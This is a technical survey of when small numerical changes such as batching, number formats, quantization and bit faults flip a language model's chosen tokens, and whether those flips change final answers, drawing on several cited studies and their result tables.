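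The cutoff of 0.001 serves mainly to limit extra computation. To make a model's output agree across two number formats, Du and colleagues repeated the last step of the calculation in 32-bit whenever the gap was below this cutoff. They estimate that switching formats typically moves a logit by about 0.026, so positions with much larger gaps could flip too. But the low cutoff kept the extra work to between 0.7% and 1.4% of positions and the slowdown to less than 4%.

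A gap cutoff scaled to a particular change is the right choice for checking whether that change could alter greedy output, because it follows from the flip condition. Entropy is better for finding positions where sampling could take the text in many directions.

### Which tokens are uncertain?

Zhou and colleagues took about 6.6 billion tokens that five models wrote while answering competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and sorted them by the characters they contained. The table gives the mean entropy for each kind of token, calculated from the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

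| Kind of token | Mean entropy (nats) | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 0.535 | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.238 | 0.11 to 0.43 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.163 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Digits | 0.047 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| First piece of a two-piece word | 0.447 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Second piece of a two-piece word | 0.050 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

The first and second pieces of a word differ in certainty because the first largely settles which word the model is writing, and the second only completes it. Digits are probably so certain because many of them repeat a number from the question or an earlier line.

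A fixed entropy cutoff can pick out different kinds of token in different models. The average punctuation mark from GPT-OSS-20B, for example, has higher entropy than the average word from Gemma 4 26B.

Because the model is so certain about digits, they lower a response's average entropy, much as routine calculations lowered the average training loss on the DeepSeek solutions. At the mean entropies in the table, a response that is 60% words and 40% digits would average 0.34 nats, and one that is 30% words and 70% digits would average 0.19.

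Wang and colleagues compared the average entropy of tokens that appeared more than 100 times. The tokens with the highest averages included connectives such as "however", "thus", "because" and "wait", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. This pattern is fairly stable. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same before and after.

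All of this evidence concerns entropy. We can use it to decide where to look for positions that aren't confident, but not to tell how many instances of "however" are fragile rather than merely ambiguous.

### Several wordings or real doubt?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. With invented probabilities, it might begin with "The" (0.5), "Canberra" (0.3), "Australia" (0.1) or "It" (0.1). The entropy is 1.17 nats, but all four openings can lead to the right answer, which is a common situation. Now suppose a less knowledgeable model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. The entropy is only 0.67 nats, although this is the position where the answer could go wrong.

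The gaps, 0.51 and 0.41, don't help either. Entropy and the gap are both calculated from the probabilities alone, and the probabilities don't show whether two tokens mean the same thing.

The kinds of token at uncertain positions suggest that much of the uncertainty is about wording. A writer can usually start a sentence or join two clauses in several ways, and "thus" has many near-synonyms. Digits are harder to paraphrase, and they are the most certain tokens. But Zhou and colleagues classified tokens by their characters rather than by their role in the argument, so they didn't test this explanation, though their results are consistent with it.

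Some uncertain choices affect more than style. A model that writes "wait" is often about to recheck its work, and one that writes "thus" is about to draw a conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt scores on competition problems more than lowering it at all other positions, which suggests that the alternatives at high-entropy positions differ in more than wording. To tell whether this is true at a given position, we would have to let the model continue from each alternative and compare the answers.

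## Where do changed tokens occur when the three kinds of position are compared?

If a change can move the top-two gap by at most 0.09, the flip condition implies that only positions with smaller gaps can flip. We need experiments that record both the gap and whether the token flips at each position to learn how many positions are that close, how many of them actually flip, and whether real disturbances are larger at some positions than at others.

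### Batching noise

In the most direct comparison, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small Qwen model in float16 on passages of Wikipedia text, both one at a time and in batches of 32. They also ran every passage alone a second time as a control. The control produced no flips, so any flips in the batched run came from batching rather than random variation between runs.

Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%.

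| Top-two gap | Positions | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 | 4.41% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 3,139 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4,682 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6,720 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 to 2 | 7,370 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 0 | 0% |

Every changed token was in the lowest group, which held 4.3% of the positions. In that group, 4.41% of tokens changed, but averaging over all positions lowers the rate to 0.19% (4.3% × 4.41%).

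The middle rows cover 15,699 positions, 48% of the total, with gaps between 0.05 and 1. When the gap is below 1, the top token can't have more than 73% of the probability, so the model was far from certain at all of these positions. None of them flipped under this disturbance, and neither did the confident ones.

Even in the lowest group, 95.6% of positions kept their top token. The change in the gap had a standard deviation of only about 0.01, and about half of the recorded gaps stayed the same because the change was smaller than the smallest step float16 could record. The change was therefore usually too small to replace the top token at a position with a gap of 0.04.

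Flips cluster at uncertain positions because the gaps are small there, not because the noise is larger. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested whether batch size, position in the text, entropy and several other quantities predicted the size of the noise. Only the number format changed it by more than about 30%, and the noise was slightly smaller at uncertain positions.

The training that widens small gaps was tested by fine-tuning a version of the model on grade-school mathematics problems, with and without a penalty on such gaps, and comparing batched and unbatched answers in bfloat16. The penalty reduced the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128 out of about 30,000. The median gap at the changed tokens was 0.125 in both cases, so the penalty left fewer positions with gaps small enough for the noise to change the token, but didn't alter how large a gap the noise could overcome. It also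 lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%.

The boundary at 0.05 applies only to this setup. In a similar test on one graphics processor, the same model had no flips in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in float16 and 320 in bfloat16. The noise in bfloat16 is eight times larger than in float16, and it caused about seven times as many flips. (The 62 flips in the table probably come from an older processor.) In the mathematics answers, flips in bfloat16 occurred at gaps of up to 0.5, and one variant of the penalised model had a flip at 0.875. On Apple's graphics hardware, batching didn't change the results of the same operation.

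The share of fragile positions also depends heavily on the text. In the Wikipedia passages, 32% of positions had a gap below 0.5. In the mathematics answers, which the fine-tuned model generated itself, only about 5% had a gap below 0.375. A small model predicting prose it didn't generate is uncertain much more often than one writing out a calculation, so flip rates from the two settings aren't comparable.

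### One model in two number formats

Du and colleagues compared free generation in bfloat16 and float16. They gave the same prompts to six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and used greedy decoding in both formats. The two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Repeating a run within one format gave identical text every time. When both runs used 32-bit arithmetic throughout, they agreed on every prompt, so rounding caused the differences.

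The paper's most detailed results are for TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 mathematics problems, where 59 pairs of responses split and 41 did not. The median top-two gap was reported as about 0.00001 at the first token that differed, and 5.9 at a randomly chosen step in the pairs that never split. Thirty of the 59 gaps at splits were exactly zero, so their true median must be zero, and 0.00001 may be the lowest value on a logarithmic plot. Other measurements in the same paper give 0.039 against 5.7, and zero against 2.7, so the gap is far smaller at splits in every comparison. A gap of about 5.9 is not unusual, since the median over all tokens in the fine-tuned Qwen model's mathematics answers was 6.25.

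An exact tie occurs when two logits round to the same number. The software then picks a token by a fixed rule, such as taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary. Float16 keeps three more bits of precision, so the two logits often remain different and the other token may rank first. Felicio also found that exact ties account for most flips when the disturbance is very small.

To see whether the splits also involved larger errors, Du and colleagues traced the difference between the two formats through all 22 layers. The difference grew steadily from layer to layer. At the last layer, it was slightly smaller in the responses that split (1.02) than in those that didn't (1.14). This agrees with the batching result, in that the error is present everywhere but changes the token only where the gap is small enough.

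Three further experiments looked for the stage of the calculation at which the two tokens change places.

In the first, they took the 34 splits that recurred when they recomputed the step from scratch. They ran the model in bfloat16 but replaced the output of one layer with its float16 version. If the earlier layers had already caused the split, this should nearly always have produced the float16 token. Replacing a layer before the last did so only about 36% of the time. Replacing the last layer raised this to 65%, and replacing the output of the normalisation step that follows it raised it to 71%. In 21% of cases, the model still produced the bfloat16 token after that last replacement, which leaves only the final multiplication, which turns the model's internal values into logits, as the possible cause.

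The second experiment applied that final multiplication at every layer to get a provisional top token. In the responses that split, the two formats gave the same token at least 93% of the time at each earlier layer reported, but only 76% of the time at the last layer. One layer before the end, the eventual token already ranked first in 39% of these responses, compared with 90% of the others. The gap in the split responses then shrank from 0.33 to 0.04 at the last layer, while in the others it grew from 2.1 to 5.7.

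A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and these stored results carry their own rounding errors. In the third experiment, Du and colleagues gave the bfloat16 model the results stored by the float16 run, and 47.5% of the 59 splits switched to the float16 token. When the step was recomputed from scratch, 25 of the 59 splits disappeared. The two tokens change places at the last stage, but errors from earlier tokens often help cause the switch.

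Their repair uses this by repeating the final multiplication in 32-bit whenever the gap is below 0.001. It raised the share of TinyLlama's responses that were identical in both formats from 41% to 63% on the mathematics problems and by 25 points on each of two coding benchmarks. Recomputing only the two leading tokens' logits worked equally well, which suggests that lower-ranked tokens played almost no part in these flips. Recomputing at every position did slightly worse (60%) than recomputing at the few selected ones, because it altered some choices that had been safe. It also took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

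Correcting about 1% of positions removed 22 of the 59 splits. Of the other 37, eight had gaps below the cutoff and 29 had gaps above it. Du and colleagues attribute those 29 to errors that built up earlier and overturned an already decisive lead. That may be true of some, but a gap above 0.001 isn't necessarily a decisive lead. Bfloat16 logits usually move in steps far larger than 0.001, so the cutoff selects little besides exact ties. Thirty of the splits had gaps below it, the same as the number of exact ties, and the share of positions it selected is close to the 1.16% of ties in Felicio's median test. A position with a gap of one or two steps would be above the cutoff and still fragile.

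The repair's effect also varies by model and batch size. It raised agreement by 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 8 for Mistral-7B and 3 for Qwen2.5-3B. It didn't help a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, where all 100 responses split, 86 of them within the first ten tokens. Some Qwen models produce invalid numbers internally when run in float16, which repairing near-ties can't fix. The repair also stopped helping TinyLlama at a batch size of 8.

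This design records only the first split in each response, because the two texts differ from then on. Unlike the batching table, it therefore doesn't give a flip rate for each group of gaps. Digits were overrepresented eightfold among the changed tokens, which is surprising because Zhou and colleagues found digits to be the most certain kind of token. Perhaps the digits that changed were mostly results of sums that a small model can't do reliably, but nobody seems to have checked this.

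### A decoder that ignores the neighbours

Rounding disturbs every position by a similar small amount. Other changes don't, and for them the gap is a poorer guide.

In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) studied a different kind of language model, the continuous diffusion model. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with random numbers and refines them over many steps until each position has a meaningful list of numbers, called a vector. It converts the vectors into tokens only at the end. In one such model, ELF, the native decoder uses the vectors at all positions together to produce the tokens. Du and Ma compared this decoder with a simple readout, a linear formula that converts each vector on its own, by running both on the same vectors.

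The readout chose the same token as the native decoder 97.17% of the time. In a second model, AURORA-LM, the figure was 95.74%.

The errors were concentrated among numbers and rare words. To find out which errors mattered, Du and Ma corrected half of them in each text, choosing them in different orders. Every corrected version therefore had the same agreement with the native decoder and differed only in which errors were corrected. They then measured the loss of another language model, GPT-2 Large, on each version.

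Correcting the errors with the smallest native gaps first was worse than correcting errors at random, by 0.018 nats per token. Correcting rare words first was better than random by 0.010. In a later test on news summaries, correcting the errors with the largest gaps first was better than random by 0.107 nats. Some of the errors must have been at positions where the native decoder had a clear preference, because the order of the gaps would hardly have mattered if every error had been a near-tie. Correcting those errors lowered GPT-2's loss the most, though a lower loss doesn't show that a text is more accurate.

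A likely reason is that the readout can't use the surrounding positions, which the native decoder sometimes relies on. Du and Ma kept eight vectors in each text fixed and altered only the others. When they altered these moderately, the native decoder changed between 1.1% and 2.4% of its choices at the fixed positions, depending on the version of ELF. The readout changed none, since it processes one vector at a time. Where the neighbours matter a lot, removing them could shift a logit much more than rounding would, so a gap that easily protects against rounding may be too small. Agreement also fell to about 89% for ELF and 90% for AURORA-LM when the same readouts were applied to versions trained to write news summaries.

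### Compressed models that fill in blanks

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding*, worked with a more common type of diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in. At each step, the decoder fills every blank in the current block where the model gives its top choice a probability of at least 0.9. If no blank qualifies, it must still fill the one where the model is most confident. It never revises a token once written.

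They compressed the weights and intermediate values of two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, to 4 bits and ran the models on grade-school math problems. At every step, they also ran the uncompressed model on the same partly filled text, without adding its output to the text. They counted a flip whenever it would have written a different token from the compressed model.

| | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
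|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens written below the threshold | 16.5% | 29.2% |
| Flip rate below the threshold | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Flip rate above the threshold | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Share of lasting token flips that were below the threshold | 97.1% | 88.8% |

The last row counts only flips that remained in the returned answer. For LLaDA, we can calculate it from the other rows. Tokens below the threshold contribute 16.5% × 6.0% = 0.99 flips per hundred tokens, and those above it contribute 83.5% × 0.04% = 0.03, so about 97% of the flips occur below the threshold. The same calculation for Dream also gives 97%, well above the reported 88.8%, probably because Dream's decoder writes one token at the start of each block without applying the threshold, which creates a third group of tokens.

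A probability of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the runner-up, so every token above the threshold has a gap of at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Even 4-bit compression rarely changed the top token when the gap was that large. The 6.0% flip rate below the threshold is for fragile and ambiguous positions combined.

In LLaDA and Dream, compression can also change which blank the decoder fills first when two are almost equally promising. This error can't occur in a left-to-right model. If we count these changes as flips too, the share of flips that occur below the threshold rises to 99.5% for LLaDA and 96.7% for Dream.

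Xu and colleagues sorted tokens by the model's confidence after compression, whereas the batching experiment could sort positions by their gap before batching. If the original model was confident at a position and compression made it unsure, that position would count as below the threshold. This could make the flips look more concentrated below the threshold than they would if sorted by the original model's confidence.

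Compression lowers confidence. With another compression method, the gap between LLaDA's top two tokens shrank by 26% at positions where the original model's top choice had a probability of at least 0.3. Xu and colleagues explain that noise added to thousands of logits at once is likely to raise at least one of the top token's competitors. As a result, more positions fell below the threshold for writing a token, and the model needed up to 13% more steps per response. But where the original model would have written a token and the compressed one would not, their top choices matched 97.9% of the time, compared with 68.3% over all the blanks.

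### What happens when the disturbance grows?

All the results that show clear concentration come from disturbances that are small compared with most gaps. The calculation below applies larger and larger movements to the gaps in the batching table to show how the pattern fades. It assumes that the movements are normally distributed with the same spread at every position, that gaps are evenly spaced within each row, and that only the top two tokens compete.

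| Standard deviation of the gap's movement | Positions that flip | Share of flips at gaps below 0.05 | Share of flips at gaps below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | about 20% | 11% | about 90% |
| 10 | about 44% | 5% | about 58% |

Across all positions, 4.3% have a gap below 0.05 and 52% have a gap below 1, so the flips in the last row are distributed across gap sizes in almost the same way as the positions. The flip rates are rough estimates. The first row predicts about 112 flips, but the real float16 noise, with a similar standard deviation, caused 62, partly because rounding left half of the gaps unchanged.

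Ordinary compression falls in the middle of this table. Felicio's measurements imply that storing weights in 8 bits moves the gap at close positions by roughly 0.1 on average, and that storing them in 4 bits moves it by about 1. At 4 bits, flips should therefore still be rare at confident positions, but they should no longer occur only at near-ties. A cutoff of 0.05, which caught every flip in the batching experiment, would miss most of the flips at 4 bits.

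The type of flip also changes with the size of the disturbance. Among Felicio's mildly compressed models, those with a KL divergence below 0.05 nats, swaps between the top two tokens made up a median of 92% of flips. When the limit was raised to 0.25 nats, the median fell to 87%, because a larger disturbance makes tokens ranked third or lower more likely to replace the top token.

With simple rounding, the median KL divergence was 0.0009 nats at 8 bits, 0.11 at 4 bits and 0.34 at 3 bits. At 2 bits it rose to between 8 and 18 nats, and 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed. Swaps between two tokens can't explain a rate that high, because a random disturbance that favours neither token reverses their order at most half the time. Many other tokens must have become able to take first place, and the reference model's ranking must have had almost no influence on which one did. At 2 bits, therefore,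 sorting positions by their original gap no longer separates safe ones from fragile ones, and the average flip rate describes the damage adequately.

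## Does a changed token at an uncertain position change the answer?

In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, opening with "Canberra" instead of "The" leaves the answer correct, but writing "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" later makes it wrong. A flip rate would count both changes equally. We have to look at what the model writes next to tell them apart.

The usual method is to sample many continuations from a given token and measure the share that reach the right answer. This share estimates the model's probability of success from that point.

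Suppose the model picks a token with probability π. The success probability is S after that token and S′ on average after the alternatives. Before the choice it is πS + (1 − π)S′, so picking the token lowers it by

drop = (1 − π)(S′ − S).

Suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6 and always leads to the right answer, while "Sydney" has a probability of 0.4 and never does. The success probability is 0.6 before the choice. Picking "Sydney" lowers it by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the probability of "Canberra" times the difference in success probability between the two choices. For the opening word of the reply, the alternatives have almost equal success probabilities, so the drop is close to zero however unsure the model is. A large drop requires both an uncertain choice and alternatives that lead to different answers.

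### Sixty-four continuations at every token

Ko and colleagues measured these drops token by token. They gave seven open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the same 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (grade-school arithmetic), 100 from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and all 30 from the AIME 2025 contest. Each model wrote one response per problem. At each token, the researchers generated 64 new continuations and compared the success rate just before the token with the rate just after it.

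Rates based on 64 attempts are noisy, so a token counts as a cliff only if

p_before − p_after > 0.1 + 1.645 × √[p_before(1 − p_before)/64 + p_after(1 − p_after)/64].

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided test at the 95% level.

In one AIME response by Qwen3-4B, for example, a token lowered the success rate from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error is √(0.214/64 + 0.224/64) = 0.083, so the drop of 0.35 is well above the threshold of 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.236. A drop of 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.40, would not count, because the threshold there is about 0.24.

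Another response, by Llama-3.1-8B, contains an example of a cliff. The model had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. While factorising, it wrote a second 7 where the 3 belonged. Most continuations from that digit gave a wrong answer, and this response ended with 22 instead of 25.

Studying a 500-token response this way requires about 8 million tokens of continuations, and the whole study used 4,047 GPU-hours. The study found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 responses.

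### Resampling without the cliff

To test whether the cliffs caused the failures, Ko and colleagues took incorrect responses that contained a cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. Llama-3.1-8B had 21 such responses on GSM1K. It reached the right answer on 23% of attempts that kept the cliff token and 60% of attempts that started before it. The 95% interval for the difference is 23 to 50 percentage points, which excludes zero despite the small sample.

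It was much weaker for some other models. Qwen3-4B went from 36% to 38% on GSM1K, but this is based on only four responses, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

Every response reached the right answer at least once in 64 attempts when its first cliff token was removed. When the token was kept, 67% to 100% of responses did, depending on the model and benchmark. So a cliff usually makes success less likely without ruling it out, and 32% of the responses that contained a cliff still ended with the right answer.

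The AIME response by Qwen3-4B is one of these. After the drop from 0.69 to 0.34, the success rate fell again at a later token, from 0.44 to 0.16. Then the model wrote "But wait" and started correcting its arithmetic, and the rate rose to 0.80. Neither drop occurred at the miscalculated number itself, so a search for the first visible mistake would have missed both.

### Which tokens are cliffs?

Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs into three types. Deterministic cliffs are tokens the model was almost certain to write, with entropy below 0.056 nats. Uncertain cliffs are the model's first choice at a position with higher entropy. Sampled-off cliffs are tokens that random sampling picked instead of the model's first choice. Each cell gives the type's share of cliffs, then its share of all tokens.

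| Model | Near-certain | Uncertain first choice | Against first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% / 69.1% | 34.4% / 27.8% | 17.7% / 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% / 73.9% | 36.1% / 23.6% | 19.4% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 32.2% | 28.2% / 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% / 66.8% | 25.2% / 28.3% | 52.8% / 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% / 73.5% | 25.3% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 4.0% |
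| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% / 74.3% | 28.8% / 22.0% | 62.2% / 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% / 77.6% | 29.8% / 19.7% | 21.4% / 2.7% |

Sampled tokens that were not the model's first choice are 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs as among all tokens. Qwen3-8B had 17 such cliffs. When Ko and colleagues replaced each one with the model's first choice, the success rate rose in 15 cases.

Most sampled tokens that differ from the model's first choice are still harmless. Llama-3.1-8B had 67 sampled-off cliffs in 230 responses, or about 0.3 per response. If we assume its responses averaged 200 tokens, the average response would contain nearly ten tokens that weren't the first choice, and about 3% of those would be cliffs.

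The near-certain tokens are harder to explain. They make up 9% to 48% of cliffs, and their share rises with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families. Ko and colleagues interpret this as a shift in larger models from random sampling errors to errors the model is bound to make.

However, the formula for the drop rules out a real cliff at such a token. If π is above 0.99, the drop can't exceed 0.01, and a cliff requires a drop of at least 0.18. In this study, the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens and leave a 99% token as the only option. Any continuation that starts just before the token will therefore include it, so the true drop should be exactly zero.

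The most likely explanation is noise. If the success probability is 0.5 both before and after a token, two estimates from 64 continuations will differ by enough to count as a cliff about once in 300 times. That is rare for one token, but the study tested every token in 1,610 responses.

If noise is equally common at all positions, we can also estimate how many of the other cliffs are false. Qwen3-8B had 46 cliffs at near-certain positions, which made up 69% of its tokens, so we would expect about 21 of the 50 cliffs in the remaining 31% to be false. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 14 of 99. This estimate is rough, but it fits the resampling results, where removing a cliff helped the Llama models much more than the larger Qwen models.

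Two other results make more sense on this reading. Qwen3-0.6B had the same first choice as Qwen3-8B at 44 of the 46 near-certain cliffs, as we would expect if these were ordinary predictable tokens. When Ko and colleagues checked only every fourth token, they found 41% of the cliffs. They point out that a sharp drop can recover within four tokens, but a chance dip in one estimate would also disappear.

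A model can also fail at positions where it is confident. If it is certain to write a wrong digit, its probability of success is already low before that position, so writing the digit causes no sharp drop. MiniMax's models, for example, could fail to write a name without any such drop.

### Replacing or disturbing a token

Cliffs come from tokens the model sampled itself. Other experiments change the token from outside, which is closer to what compression or rounding does.

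In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a looped model that passes its internal state through the same layers 32 times before choosing each token. They call a token hard if its lead over the highest-scoring alternative fell by more than 1.5 logits from its peak by the last pass. About 11% of tokens were hard, and these usually had high entropy.

Replacing up to five hard tokens per response with random picks from the top three candidates turned 52.9% of correct GSM8K responses wrong, compared with 31.3% for easy tokens. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 71.9% for hard tokens and 25.9% for easy ones.

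These numbers are less decisive than they look because the rest of each response stayed fixed, so a wrong digit in the middle couldn't affect any later step. The grader looks for the final answer in a set format, so the test probably detects mainly damage to the line that states the answer.

In a better test from the same paper, Yu and colleagues let the model continue generating. They subtracted part of an early pass's logits from the final logits, which sometimes changes the top token. The table shows how GSM8K accuracy changed when they did this only at certain tokens.

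| Tokens adjusted | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33.2% |
| Hard only | 10.7% | 35.7% |
| Easy only | 89.0% | 34.7% |
| All | 100% | 36.4% |

Adjusting the hard tokens gave the larger gain from far fewer positions. But the adjustment changes the top token at 8.8% of hard positions and only 0.8% of easy ones, which is about 550 hard tokens and 430 easy ones in the original responses. Hard tokens had 56% of the changes and 63% of the sum of the two separate gains. A changed hard token therefore seems to matter only slightly more than a changed easy one, and hard tokens matter more overall because they change more often.

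Yu and colleagues also looked at the 2% to 3% of positions where another token had ranked first at some point in the last 16 passes. They substituted that token and let the model finish. This made 23.9% of correct responses incorrect and 9.9% of incorrect ones correct, so changing a token at an unstable position usually didn't affect whether the answer was correct.

The effect can also spread through a conversation. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) simulated a committee of five agents that spent 20 rounds choosing between three designs for a national health system. All five agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding. The researchers shifted the model's internal state at a single token and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. In tests limited to content tokens, which exclude punctuation, the text changed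 in 136 of 1,260 trials (10.8%) at positions with a small top-two gap and in none of the 1,260 trials at positions with a large gap.

The direction of the shift also mattered. In a separate test, shifts designed to shrink the gap changed the text 43% of the time, while shifts of the same size designed to widen it did so 2.5% of the time.

These figures count changed text. To see whether the decision changed, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai ran the committee to the end after 15 of the changes. All 15 left lasting differences in the text, but only four altered an agent's stated preference or a decision, and three altered the committee's final choice. Because they selected the 15 cases, three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often a change alters the final choice. The policy question also had no right answer, so we can't say whether any of the changes did harm.

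### From changed responses to wrong ones

The clearest figures on harm come from an experiment on memory faults. When many users share a system prompt, a server can store the model's intermediate results for that prompt and reuse them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped one bit in those stored results while Qwen3-8B answered questions with greedy decoding. They repeated this for 30 randomly chosen values and looked at questions the model normally got right.

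| Task | Responses that changed | Responses that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python programs) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Whether a changed token changes the answer depends heavily on the task. A program can use different variable names or a different loop and still pass its tests, and Du and colleagues found that programs generated with two number formats can give the same results even when their tokens differ. A trivia answer is only a few tokens long, so it rarely changes, but when it does, the change usually alters the answer itself. TriviaQA responses change far less often than responses in the other two tasks, yet TriviaQA's harm rate is about the same as that of MBPP+.

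The figures count only answers that went from right to wrong. Some wrong answers presumably became right, so the net loss of accuracy would be smaller. On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the harmed responses also failed to close the answer tag, so part of the harm there came from not finishing in the required format.

In the same study, Yamamoto and Matsuura also measured which questions were at risk, without using any faults. They recorded the smallest top-two gap in the normal response to each question and sampled 16 answers per question to see how often the model was wrong.

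A small gap was generally better at predicting which responses would change, while errors among the sampled answers were generally better at predicting which would become wrong. On TriviaQA, all 204 harmful changes came from the 11% of questions with at least one wrong sampled answer. On MMLU-Pro, half of the questions had at least one wrong sampled answer, and they accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful changes. Responses to the other half changed in 55% of trials but almost never became wrong.

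If a model reliably solves a problem, a changed token usually leads it to the same answer by another route. If it only sometimes solves the problem, the changed token may determine whether it succeeds. Evidence from ordinary batching noise supports this. Changing which prompts shared a batch altered 11% of the MBPP+ responses but made none of them wrong.

### How much of the uncertainty matters?

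Wang and colleagues tried both lowering and raising the temperature at high-entropy positions, whose tokens they call "forking tokens". Raising it there gave much better scores on AIME problems than raising it at all the other positions, which could make the model write nonsense.

The same paper's training results support this. Compared with reinforcement learning on all positions, when training used only the most uncertain fifth, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other four fifths led to much worse results.

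These experiments show that the high-entropy group contains many of the positions that matter for learning, but not that a typical position in it matters, because each experiment changed thousands of positions at once.

Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 7.6 million tokens of text written by a related 32-billion-parameter model. Wherever the small model's first choice differed from the token in the text, they had the large model continue from each of the two tokens to the end of the sentence, then used a third model to judge whether the meaning had changed. They classed a difference as neutral if the meaning stayed the same, as with "Let us" instead of "Let's", and as divergent if it altered the meaning, logic or conclusion of the sentence.

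| Text | Tokens that differed | Tokens that were divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

Slightly under half of the differences were divergent, and the small model's entropy at those tokens was on average 3.8 times its entropy at the rest. Even that share may overstate how many differences change the answer, since a sentence's meaning can change while the final answer stays correct.

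To check that the labels marked the tokens that mattered, Fu, Ge and colleagues took 17 AIME questions that the large model could solve. They let the small model write everything except the divergent tokens, which came from the large model. Together the models solved 16 of the 17, with the large model supplying only 3% of the tokens. Although the sample is small, this is strong evidence that most of the small model's disagreements with the large model can stay in the text without harming the answer.

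Finding those tokens without running the continuations is harder. The practical version of the system uses a small network to predict which tokens will diverge, mainly from the small model's logits and internal state. The system raised the small model's accuracy by a factor of 4.6, but used the large model for 12.9% of tokens.

Under a narrower definition of importance, a much lower share of high-entropy tokens counts as important. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach". To find them, the researchers grouped phrases of three to five tokens by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy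 tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected only variations in phrasing or calculation.

The figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. If they make up less than 10% of the most uncertain 30% of tokens, the planning tokens in that group are under 3% of all tokens. The group contains more than half of all planning tokens, so they make up less than 6% of the text. They are still more common at uncertain positions than elsewhere. The other tokens in the group can also matter. The second 7 in the factorisation of 1,092 wouldn't count as a planning token, but it made the answer wrong.

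Low-entropy positions matter too. *TIP* (2026) tested which tokens are useful when a small model learns from a larger model's judgements of the small model's text. Training on half of the tokens, chosen by entropy, matched or beat training on all of them on most benchmarks, and raised one Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 71.0 to 74.0. Keeping even fewer tokens often gave worse results than using all of them, which suggests that some of the discarded low-entropy tokens were useful.

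### Finding the positions that matter

An uncertain position matters to the answer if the change under study can make a different token the most likely and the model is less likely to succeed after that token. The gap between the top two tokens helps assess only the first condition. Testing the second requires continuing the text from the different token.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) found in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that entropy alone would flag positions where the model was choosing between "company" and "company's", so they also test whether changing the token changes the answer. They take the positions with the highest entropy, replace the token at each one with several likely alternatives, and let the model continue several times from each alternative. They keep a position if a large enough share of the continuations from any alternative ends in a different answer.

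They applied this to a model that decides whether two numbers in a financial report refer to the same fact. The positions that mattered included one where the model chose between "2024" and "2023" and another where it chose between "different" and "consistent".

The procedure needs a control that runs the same number of continuations from the original token and the substitute, as Ko and colleagues did on either side of a cliff. If the model often changes its answer even when it continues from the original token, a different answer after the substitute is weak evidence that the substitute caused the change. Choosing positions by the gap between the top two tokens, instead of by entropy, would also focus the search on positions where the disturbance is most likely to change the token.

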